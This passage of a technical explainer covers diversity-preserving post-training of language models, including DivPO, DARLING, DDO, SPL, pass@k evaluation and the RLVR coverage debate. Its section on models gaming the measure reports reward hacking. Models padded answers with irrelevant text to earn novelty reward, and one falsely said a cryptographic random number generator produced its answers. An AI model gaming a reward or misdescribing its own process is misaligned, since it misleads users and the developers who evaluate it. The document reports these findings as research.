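| Inverse probability scaling | 50/50 | A way to group equivalent answers; lower limit on frequency | Grids, HypoSpace, molecules | No effect if every answer counts as different |
| Entropy with a similarity penalty | Between 90/10 and 50/50 if a KL penalty remains | Pairwise comparisons; similarity measure and several weights | Mainly proofs | Depends on the similarity measure |

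## Choosing training pairs and rewards by rarity as well as quality

A developer can also keep the usual training method and change the pairs or rewards that go into it. Ordinary preference training favours answers only for their quality, while the methods below also favour answers that differ from the model's other answers to the same prompt. The model then learns most from answers that are both good and rare.

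### How DivPO picks its pairs

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, uses the ordinary DPO loss. Developers who build DPO pairs from a model's own answers usually choose the answer with the highest reward and reject the one with the lowest. DivPO picks a different pair for each prompt:

1. Sample a pool of answers from the model.
2. Score every answer with a reward model.
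3. Multiply the gap between the highest and lowest scores by a threshold ρ. Answers within that distance of the highest score form the high set, and answers within that distance of the lowest score form the low set.
4. Choose the rarest answer in the high set.
5. Reject the commonest answer in the low set.

Suppose the prompt asks for a good Mother's Day gift, the pool contains seven answers and ρ is 25%.

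| Answer | Reward score | Probability under the model | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10 | 30% | High |
| Spa day | 9 | 20% | High |
| Herb garden | 8.5 | 2% | High |
| Chocolates | 6 | 15% | Neither |
| Gift card | 4 | 10% | Low |
| Vacuum cleaner | 3 | 1% | Low |
| Lottery ticket | 2 | 3% | Low |

The scores span 8 points, and 25% of 8 is 2, so the high set starts at 8 and the low set ends at 4. DPO would choose flowers and reject the lottery ticket, promoting the model's most common answer. DivPO chooses the herb garden and rejects the gift card. The herb garden scores 1.5 points less than flowers, but training now promotes a good idea that users seldom see and discourages a mediocre one that they see often.

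At ρ = 0, DivPO picks the same pair as DPO. At ρ = 50%, both cut-offs are at 6 and every answer is eligible.

When all acceptable answers have the same score, Lanchantin and colleagues put them all in both the chosen and rejected sets, so DivPO trains the model to prefer the rarest acceptable answer to the most common one. If a model splits two equally good answers 90/10, this pushes it towards the less common one, whereas the standard RLHF optimum would keep the 90/10 split. The push should reverse if the rare answer becomes the common one, but only when training keeps drawing new pools of answers, as online DivPO does at every step. Offline DivPO builds all its pairs from the starting model, so the pairs don't prevent the model from overshooting an even split.

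### Three measures of rarity

Lanchantin and colleagues tested three ways to decide which answer is rarest:

- **Model probability** treats an answer as rarer if the model assigns it a lower probability. It needs no comparison with the other answers. But longer answers have lower probabilities, so on free-form text this measure would tend to favour them.
- **Word frequency** treats an answer as rarer if its words appear less often in the pool. It is cheap to calculate, but it treats a synonym as a new idea.
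- **A language-model judge** reads the pool and picks the most and least unusual answers. It could recognise a repeated idea in new words, but it costs the most. Lanchantin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model about 50 times the size of the one in training.

They compared all three on a task in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to list five words for a story with a given title. They drew 16 lists per title, so the maximum was 80 different words. The table gives the average number of different words, followed by the win rate against the starting model, as scored by the reward model ArmoRM.

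| ρ | Model probability | Word frequency | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.3 (84%) | 34.9 (85%) | 31.4 (79%) |
| 30% | 54.3 (68%) | 43.7 (72%) | 42.3 (72%) |
| 50% | 72.1 (40%) | 55.3 (55%) | 56.9 (48%) |

DPO reduced the number of different words from the starting model's 47.8 to 31.1, with a win rate of 84%. At ρ = 30%, model probability gives the most variety but the lowest win rate, so comparing the measures at the same ρ is misleading. The differences are smaller at similar win rates. Model probability at ρ = 20% gave 44.4 words and a win rate of 76%, close to word frequency at ρ = 30%. Its lead is clearer at lower win rates. At ρ = 40% it gave 64.6 words and a win rate of 54%, compared with 55.3 words and 55% for word frequency at ρ = 50%.

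### Results on personas and stories

In the persona task, the starting model had named more than one character in ten Astrid. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was valid JSON (a format for structured data) with a first name, city and occupation, and 0 otherwise. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 personas with each model and divided the number of different values for each attribute by the number of valid answers. The table averages this ratio over the three attributes.

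| Training | Different values | Valid answers | ArmoRM quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| Offline DivPO, word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| Offline DivPO, model probability | 45.7% | 97.3% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO, word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |
| Online DivPO, model probability | 46.3% | 98.3% | 0.134 |

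Online DivPO was up to 45.6 percentage points more diverse than online DPO (54.1% versus 8.5%). The paper's abstract gives this as "45.6% more diverse", which understates a more than sixfold difference. Among 10,000 personas, online DivPO produced about 5,400 different values per attribute, compared with about 850 for online DPO, with almost no loss of validity or quality.

This task suits DivPO unusually well because a program can check validity, and rarity is easy to define for a name or a city. However, more variety isn't always more realistic. Online DivPO with word frequency produced a different occupation for about 65% of its personas, while many people in a real population share the same job. A developer who wants a realistic population would need to match known frequencies instead.

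The trade-off is larger in the story results. At ρ = 30% with model probability, DivPO's word lists contained 74.6% more different words than DPO's, but their average ArmoRM score was about 6% lower. The win rate at this setting fell from 84% to 68%, although the abstract describes win rates as similar to those of standard methods. At ρ = 10%, the win rate stayed at 84%, but the gain in different words was only about 10%. ArmoRM also supplied the training scores, so we can't tell from these figures whether the models had learned to exploit its errors.

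Lanchantin and colleagues then gave each word list to the original Llama model and asked it for a one-paragraph story. At ρ = 30%, the 16 stories for each title contained an average of 814 different words and had a quality score of 0.160, compared with 708 words and 0.164 for DPO. The model that wrote the stories had no DivPO training, so this tests only the effect of varied prompts. On general instructions, they report 46.2% more diversity than DPO and a 2.4% better win rate.

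### Giving unusual stories more weight

DivPO needs new samples and a reward model. A developer who already has preference pairs made from several rated answers to each prompt can keep them and change how much each pair counts. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*. They calculate each story's deviation, or how much it differs from all the other training stories for the same prompt. As VentureBeat explains, training then gives more weight to rare, high-quality stories. If the weight were proportional to deviation, a preferred story with a deviation of 0.6 would count three times as much as one with 0.2.

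Chung and colleagues added these weights to DPO and to ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model. According to The Decoder, the resulting texts were 23% more diverse, while a quality score based on Reddit data fell by 5%. One test prompt asked for a story about a frightened new king. GPT-4o wrote mostly about nervous rulers, while the modified Llama-3.1-8B wrote about bear princes and supernatural underwater events. The Decoder also reports that human testers supported the findings.

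Weighting changes less than DivPO because it keeps the same preferred story in each pair, so an unusual story that readers disliked doesn't become a positive example. But it can only emphasise variety already in the dataset.

### Multiplying quality by novelty

Reinforcement learning doesn't use fixed pairs, so the developer has to build rarity into the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. For each prompt, they sample eight answers, and a classifier judges which of them mean the same thing. An answer's reward is then

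quality score × share of the other answers that differ from it.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, each with a quality score of 0.9, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The other two jokes keep a reward of 0.9. The average reward is 0.75, so the update makes the "bug" jokes less likely and the other two more likely, although all four are equally good.

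Multiplying quality by novelty also prevents novelty from making up for a complete lack of quality. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an answer with a novelty of 1 and a quality of 0 gets 0 when the scores are multiplied and 1 when they are added. In practice the choice mattered little. After putting both scores on the same scale, Li and colleagues got 5.23 distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench by adding them, compared with 5.49 by multiplying.

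However, the result of multiplying quality by novelty depends on where zero falls on the quality scale, and reward model scores have no natural zero. If two answers both score −2, a common one with a novelty of 0.2 gets −0.4 and a unique one with a novelty of 1 gets −2, so training would favour the common answer. A developer should therefore shift the scores so that acceptable answers are positive.

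Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. In the table, the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates judged by GPT-4o, and the last column is the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, starting model | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
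| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, starting model | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

DARLING preserved or increased variety while raising quality. But much of its quality advantage over GRPO comes from leaving out a normalization step rather than from its novelty reward. GRPO normally divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies small, noisy differences between scores. Removing this step from GRPO as well closed 3.8 points of the 6.4-point gap on AlpacaEval and 7.0 points of the 7.7-point gap on creative writing. The gain in variety depends on the novelty reward, since GRPO without the step still produced only 2.28 distinct answers. On Arena-Hard's technical prompts, DARLING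 scored 31.1% and ordinary GRPO 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

The NoveltyBench result is also less independent than it looks. Li and colleagues trained DARLING's classifier on 1,000 of the labelled pairs used to build NoveltyBench's classifier, so the two may well misclassify the same answers.

For competition mathematics, DARLING used a second classifier, trained to recognise different solution strategies, and gave wrong solutions no reward. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it beat GRPO by an average of 3.5 points at the first attempt and 7.6 points within 128 attempts. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the gain within 128 attempts was 10.2 points. The paper reports a first-attempt gain of 1.9 points for the larger model, but the scores it lists for the four tests give an average gain of 3.9. Exploring more varied solutions during training can improve even single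 attempts if it leads the model to better methods.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measures novelty in the reward differently, using a determinantal point process, which scores a whole set of answers by the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two answers with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², so it is 1 if they are unrelated, 0.75 if k is 0.5 and 0 if they are identical. This measure reflects degrees of similarity, whereas DARLING's classifier only labels two answers as the same or different.

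A varied group of answers can still contain only the model's usual ideas. The Diversified GRPO baseline in *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies quality by diversity within the group. It can also multiply the result by each answer's distance from a set of answers that a frozen reference model wrote to the same prompt.

### Agents that can succeed in several ways

An agent that shops online can find the same laptop charger through a search, a filter or a brand page. If training leaves it with only one route, it may fail when a page on that route stops working. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called DDO, which changes both the training data and the target for each training pair.

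Data collection starts by restoring the environment to a point partway through a successful run. A larger model proposes different actions from that point and continues the run to the end after each one. This produces several actions for the same situation, each labelled as a success or a failure according to how its run ended.

When a pair contains a success and a failure, DDO uses the ordinary DPO loss. When both actions succeed, it sets target odds between them. By default, the target is the square root of the odds under the reference model, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, the same change SPL makes at a global temperature of 2. Training stops shifting the odds toward the rarer action once they reach the target, whereas a fixed preference for that action would keep shifting them.

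Ko and colleagues tested DDO with Qwen3-1.7B on BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world), BabaIsAI (puzzles where the agent can change the rules) and WebShop (simulated shopping). Coverage in the table is the number of different successful routes divided by the number of attempts. All preference methods used the same branching data.

| Training | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 66% | 0.36 |
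| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DivPO-style pairs, word frequency | 67% | 0.32 |
| DivPO-style pairs, model probability | 69% | 0.33 |
| DPO at token temperature 1.5 | 67% | 0.39 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

DivPO's rule hardly helped. One likely reason is that when outcomes are only success or failure, the high set contains the successes and the low set contains the failures, so no pair compares two successful actions. A higher temperature nearly matched DDO's coverage, but with a success rate 9 points lower.

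The extra routes also helped the model recover from disruptions. When Ko and colleagues replaced one action in successful BabyAI runs and let the model continue, the DDO model still finished the task 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO. Aiming for an even split between successful actions worked less well than the square root, lowering success on BabyAI from 92% to 87% and coverage from 0.52 to 0.48. This may be because some of the reference model's preferences reflect which routes are easier to complete.

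DDO requires an environment the developer can rewind. That is possible in a game or a test copy of a shop, but not after an agent has sent a real email. DDO also needs a much larger model to find the alternatives. The one used here had 122 billion parameters, and replacing it with a 35-billion-parameter model lowered success on BabyAI to 87%.

### When rare answers are bad answers

Garbled answers are also rare, so selecting for rarity amplifies the reward model's mistakes. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are garbled but score well enough to enter DivPO's high set. A pool of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one, which will often be the rarest answer in the high set if rarity is measured by model probability or word frequency. DivPO could choose garbled text for up to 15% of prompts, compared with about 1% or 2% if it picked at random from the high set.

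The threshold can also let in bad answers that the reward model scored correctly. DivPO sets its cut-offs from the range of scores, so a single outlier can move them. If the lottery ticket in the gift example scored −30 instead of 2, the range would be 40 points and the high set would include the six answers that scored 0 or more. DivPO would then choose the vacuum cleaner, the rarest of the six, despite its score of 3. A rule based on rank, such as taking the top three answers of seven, would prevent this. Neither rule helps when the whole pool is poor, because both always accept at least the top-scoring answer. A developer can skip such prompts by also requiring a minimum score.

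### When the model games the measure

If the reward includes a measure of variety, the model may learn to raise the measure without producing the intended variety. Li and colleagues saw this when they replaced DARLING's classifier with the share of an answer's four-word runs that appear in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the model often switched language or added reflections on the problem's difficulty. One answer gave the final result, then continued with lessons learned, similar problems and a prediction of the writer's own score. The added text was new every time but contributed nothing to the solution. First-attempt accuracy averaged 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO with no diversity reward.

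On chat prompts, the same reward matched DARLING's quality but produced only 3.59 distinct answers, compared with DARLING's 5.49. A measure of meaning is therefore harder to game, but it can still be gamed. DARLING's classifier agreed with human labels on only 78% of held-out pairs, and some of the paper's examples look like gaming. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the original 70-billion-parameter model answered 53 four times. After DARLING training, it answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, with a different explanation each time. Three of the four explanations falsely attributed the number to a cryptographically strong random number generator.

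In another example, the user asked for one shop to buy a leather wallet from, without the reasoning. The original model answered "Amazon" every time. The DARLING model suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a paragraph of reasons. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully different because the reasons differ. But the user had asked only for a name, and the extra text may have earned a novelty reward for a repeated suggestion.

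Rewarding unusual words can have a milder version of this effect. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DivPO's 16 lists contained 58 different words and DPO's contained 31, with the same average quality score. But DivPO's words included "enigmatic", "mysterious" and "inscrutable", which would probably lead to similar stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories still converge on the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training meant to preserve diversity. Developers should therefore test a model with a measure that was not used in its training and that reflects what users care about, such as a story's plot or the method used to solve a problem.

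Rarity methods also can't select an answer that the model never writes. If a model writes an unusual plot 0.1% of the time, only 1.6% of pools of 16 stories will contain it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) therefore starts with further pre-training on varied creative writing, then uses reinforcement learning to reward diversity while keeping stories complete and faithful to the prompt.

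### A similar name for a different problem

*DPL: Diverse Preference Learning Without A Reference Model* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) has a similar title to the paper by Slocum and colleagues, but "diverse" here refers to variation in people's preference labels. The method learns how desirable answers are in general while allowing for that variation, and it doesn't keep a reference model in memory. Nath and colleagues report that it learns the diversity of preferences better than existing methods on instruction following and summarisation. A model could learn from such labels how much people disagree about two stories and still write the same story every time.

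## Testing the effect on problem-solving and general ability

A more varied model is an improvement only if it still solves problems and keeps the skills it had before preference training. Variety tends to lower accuracy on the first attempt but raise the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, so test results depend on the number of attempts.

### One attempt and many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

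pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. Model A solves the easy problem 60% of the time and the hard one 0.1% of the time. Model B, whose answers are more varied, solves them 50% and 0.5% of the time. The table shows each model's average over the two problems.

| Attempts at each problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 49% | 48% |
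| 16 | 51% | 54% |
| 128 | 56% | 74% |

Model B overtakes Model A at six attempts. By then both models almost always solve the easy problem, so B's weaker first attempts hardly matter. Within 128 attempts, B has a 47% chance of solving the hard problem, compared with 12% for A.

For any single problem, pass@k rises whenever p does, so the sampling temperature that is best for one attempt is also best for 128, as Slocum and colleagues point out. More attempts change only how much each problem contributes to the average, because pass@k on an easy problem soon gets close to 1. Since pass@k flattens as p rises, Jensen's inequality implies that more even success rates give a higher average pass@k when the average p is the same. B's rates are closer together than A's. Slocum and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the inequality, arguing that spreading success rates further apart can raise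 the average.

Slocum and colleagues found that 30% to 40% of final answers in 128 attempts repeated earlier ones. They also found that SPL produced 17% more distinct answers than DPO on one mathematics test and 10% more on another. This extra variety helps only if some of the new answers are correct, because replacing a repeated wrong answer with a new wrong answer leaves pass@k unchanged.

To estimate pass@k, a developer draws n answers to a problem, counts the c correct ones and calculates

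1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One correct answer in 256 gives an estimated pass@128 of 50%. Putting p = 1/256 into the first formula would give 39%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

### Recognising the correct answer

With 128 samples, pass@k counts a problem as solved even if only one answer is correct. The user benefits only if they have a way to identify that answer, such as a set of tests for a program or a checker for a formal proof.

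Without a checker, the usual substitute is majority voting, which takes the most common answer. Model B gives the right answer to the hard problem less than once in 128 attempts on average, so voting will almost never select it. Both models would then score about 50%, erasing B's advantage. If B's wrong answers to the easy problem were all the same, voting would get that problem right only about half the time, and B would score about 25%. In Olmo 3, voting helped the varied base model far more than the Think model, but the base model still scored lower.

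A checker that accepts some wrong answers can also undo the gain. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. In 128 attempts at the hard problem, model B would average 0.64 correct answers and 1.27 wrong answers that pass, so about two-thirds of the accepted answers would be wrong.

### Soft Preference Learning on mathematics

Slocum and colleagues tested SPL on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They started with Mistral-7B after SFT on the UltraChat dataset, trained DPO and SPL versions on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1, and sampled 128 answers to each problem. They classed a MATH problem as hard if it was in the dataset's top difficulty level, and a GSM8K problem as hard if a separate model, Mistral-Instruct-7B, needed more than 64 attempts to solve it.

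The table shows pass@k on the hard problems.

| Test and attempts | DPO | DPO at token temperature 1.1 | SPL at global temperature 1.1 | SPL at global temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1 | 1.43% | 1.24% | 1.24% | 0.91% |
| GSM8K, 16 | 16.9% | 16.4% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| GSM8K, 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, 1 | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.78% | 0.85% |
| MATH, 16 | 10.2% | 10.4% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
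| MATH, 128 | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

On hard GSM8K problems, SPL with a global temperature of 1.1 led DPO by almost 10 percentage points at 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result in 84 attempts. But raising the DPO model's token temperature to 1.1, which requires no retraining, produced more than half of the 10-point gain. A global temperature of 1.2 was best on hard MATH problems but worse than plain DPO on hard GSM8K problems, so a developer should choose the temperature using problems that are not in the final test.

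DPO did best on medium problems at every number of attempts, and on easy problems at nearly every number. On medium GSM8K problems, it solved 9.0% at the first attempt and 85.3% within 128, compared with 5.8% and 81.1% for SPL at 1.1. On easy GSM8K problems, DPO's first-attempt accuracy was 34.2% and SPL's was 24.3%. Someone who asks only once would notice SPL's lower accuracy on easy problems and would see none of its gain on hard ones.

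Min-p sampling further weakens the case for SPL. When Slocum and colleagues added it to both methods, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL on hard MATH problems. They expect SPL's advantage to grow with harder problems and more attempts, but they didn't test this.

The results tables give no margins of error. Each hard group has fewer than 200 problems, so the 10-point lead on GSM8K amounts to fewer than 20 problems. GSM8K is also no longer a hard test for newer models of the same size, such as Olmo 3 Think.

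### Calibration and multiple-choice accuracy

A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. It sorts questions into bins by the model's confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |,

where n_b is the number of questions in the bin and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 80 questions with 95% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then answers 20 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.21.

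A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. For example, if it guesses among four options, assigns each 25% and is right a quarter of the time, its ECE is zero. Slocum and colleagues therefore also report accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes.

"Diverse preference learning for capability and alignment in language models" measures accuracy and calibration on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from philosophy to abstract algebra, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a misconception. The model had to begin its reply with a letter, and its confidence was the probability it gave to that letter out of A, B, C and D. DPO was less well calibrated than the SFT model it started from. SPL's calibration error fell as the global temperature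 rose, and soon dropped below the SFT model's. Global temperatures slightly above 1 also gave SPL higher accuracy than DPO.

Raising the token temperature is a simpler fix that could probably achieve much of the calibration gain. Each answer is a single token, so a higher temperature can flatten the probabilities without the risk of making a longer text incoherent. If a DPO model gives 97% to one letter and 1% to each of the others, a token temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to 77% and leaves its choice unchanged. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that token temperature works well for multiple-choice questions, but their calibration results compare SPL only with DPO at its normal temperature and with the SFT model. The small rise in accuracy is harder to explain by flattening the probabilities, because that never changes the top answer.

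Nor does matching raters' preferences guarantee calibration on facts, because a model that matches them also reproduces the raters' misconceptions.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR, in which a program checks each answer, teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it find familiar solutions sooner. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with the base models they started from on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

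Lucky guesses could produce such a result. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one in five of six clear cases, and the trained model in four of six. Results were similar on programming problems, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes the tests.

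Yue and colleagues conclude that training concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce and makes some other solutions too rare to find. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's answers extended the range of problems a model could solve.

Two replies from 2026 accept the measurements but question the conclusion. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. RLVR typically draws eight answers to each training problem. If one of them is correct, the estimated chance of a correct answer is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't extend what the model can solve, but it can still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often.

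Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average first-attempt accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where none of the eight answers was correct, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

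The Bayesian Boundary Gating method weights each training problem by how much an update could still raise pass@k and skips problems where the gain would be small. The table compares it with plain reinforcement learning.

| Test | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 | Plain RL, 256 | Gated, 1 attempt | Gated, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 75.6% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 37.1% | 78.5% |
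| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 37.1% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

Gating kept most of the first-attempt gain without losing coverage. The only large improvement was on AIME, which has 30 problems, so 10 points equals three problems. The gated method also gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones, and this alone recovered more than half of the loss on OlympiadBench. On MATH-500, stopping an ungated run after five passes worked nearly as well, with 74.0% of problems solved on the first attempt and 96.6% within 256 attempts.

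These results don't fully settle whether training adds new abilities. A base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some of the newly solvable problems may be ones it could already solve, but rarely. Chen and colleagues also tested only 7-billion-parameter models and a single training set. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard methods struggle with problems the model almost never solves because, if every sampled answer is wrong, there is no successful solution to reinforce. Chen and colleagues get some training signal from such problems by penalising the wrong answers.

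Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested whether sharpening, which concentrates probability on already likely outputs, could alone explain the gains from reinforcement learning. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for writing text to which its original version assigned high probability, whether or not the answer was correct. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 63.5%, then fell to 19.6%, because the most probable texts tend to be very short. Rewarding correct answers gave 66.9% accuracy and remained stable. On harder competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model also gained more from the correctness reward than from any form of sharpening. The experiment measured only first attempts, so it shows that the choice of reward matters, but not that rewarding correctness expands the set of problems a model can solve given hundreds of attempts.

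### Choosing a different divergence

*The Choice of Divergence*, presented at ICLR 2026, attributes lost coverage to the reverse KL penalty and replaces it. Before training, the researchers sort problems by how often the starting model solves them. They apply no penalty on the difficult ones. On those the model solves in at least six of eight attempts (seven for the Qwen models), they penalize it for no longer giving probability to correct answers that it wrote before training. This penalty is either forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

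The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, then tested it on new queries and on mathematics, which the training did not include. The mathematics column shows the average pass@k over six tests, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Queries, 1 attempt | Queries, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 52.4% |
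| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 60.2% |

Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence prevented the loss in mathematics. On the queries, reverse KL did about as well as forward KL, and every trained model in the table scored below the starting model at 16 attempts. A version that applied the penalty to all the training problems scored higher than the starting model, with 76.6%, but its first-attempt accuracy was 57.4%, below GRPO's. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. GRPO raised its average pass@k from 65.4% to 67.7%, and Jensen–Shannon divergence raised it to 70.7%, so training doesn't always reduce coverage at these values of k.

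The direction of the divergence may not be the main reason for the improvement. When the researchers tried divergences between reverse and forward KL, even the model trained with the one closest to reverse KL scored 57.9% on mathematics, far above the 48.5% with reverse KL itself. Rehearsing old correct answers could therefore account for much of the benefit. This would also fit the analysis by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, in which training with forward KL on new examples alone wipes out an old behaviour. If a fraction λ of the examples come from the old behaviour, the optimal model keeps it with probability λ. The data here include old answers, which is why forward KL preserves them.

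Other methods set a target for the mixture of answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, use an approximate forward KL objective to train a model towards a distribution in which each sampled answer's share is proportional to its reward. On a set of hard optimisation problems, solution quality was 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, let the developer choose the proportions. They first taught a model to write mathematics solutions in five languages about equally often. Training for correctness alone then concentrated the solutions in Chinese on GSM8K and in Spanish on MATH, though the reward was the same for every language. Their method adds a reward for any language that appears less often than its target. An entropy bonus can also spread the answers out, but it can't be set to produce a chosen mixture such as 50/30/20.

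### What carries over to preference training

The arithmetic of pass@k applies to any model, and any trained model should be compared with its starting point at large k. SPL's mathematics test compares SPL with DPO but leaves out the SFT model from which both began, so it can't show whether DPO reduced the number of problems the model could solve or SPL increased it.

Training length probably matters in both settings. A developer can save checkpoints during DPO, measure first-attempt accuracy and pass@k on each, and stop training when first-attempt accuracy levels off. Rehearsal, which adds an SFT loss on the starting model's correct answers, should also work with DPO because it doesn't require reinforcement learning.

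The explanation based on wasted updates applies less well to DPO. DPO already gives little weight to pairs that the model ranks correctly with confidence. It also learns from a fixed set of pairs, so common answers don't get extra updates just because the model samples them more often. A preference pair records which answer a rater liked better, not whether either is correct, so most preference data contain no success rate for deciding which prompts to skip.

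The good results for forward KL in RLVR are also only weak evidence that switching the divergence in DPO will preserve a model's problem-solving range, because f-DPO with forward KL changes how the loss scores each preference pair but doesn't rehearse stored answers.

### Skills lost in preference training

InstructGPT was an early example of the alignment tax, the loss of other skills during preference training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the loss as the reference model's average score on a set of general benchmarks minus the trained model's average.

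An average score can hide a serious loss in one skill. If three scores change from 70, 60 and 50 to 76, 61 and 37, the average falls by only 2 points although the third score falls by 13. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) notes that accuracy on a single benchmark can hide losses in the same way. A model that stops solving ten problems and starts solving ten others keeps the same accuracy.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, looked for such hidden losses with 28 existing benchmarks. They grouped the measurements by what a model can do, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. They trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on a mixture of general data and specialist legal or medical data. After training on the legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge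 test and 0.7% higher on instruction following, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

SFT caused the largest losses. DPO caused smaller ones, and when it followed SFT it partly restored what SFT had damaged. Methods that kept the model closer to its starting point reduced forgetting but also reduced the gains from training. These findings suggest that a developer who sees a drop in general skills should check the SFT stage before preference training. But the SFT and DPO data were different, and all seven models were already instruction-tuned. The study therefore measures how much general ability a finished assistant loses when it is adapted to a specialist field, which may differ from the loss when a base model is turned into an assistant.

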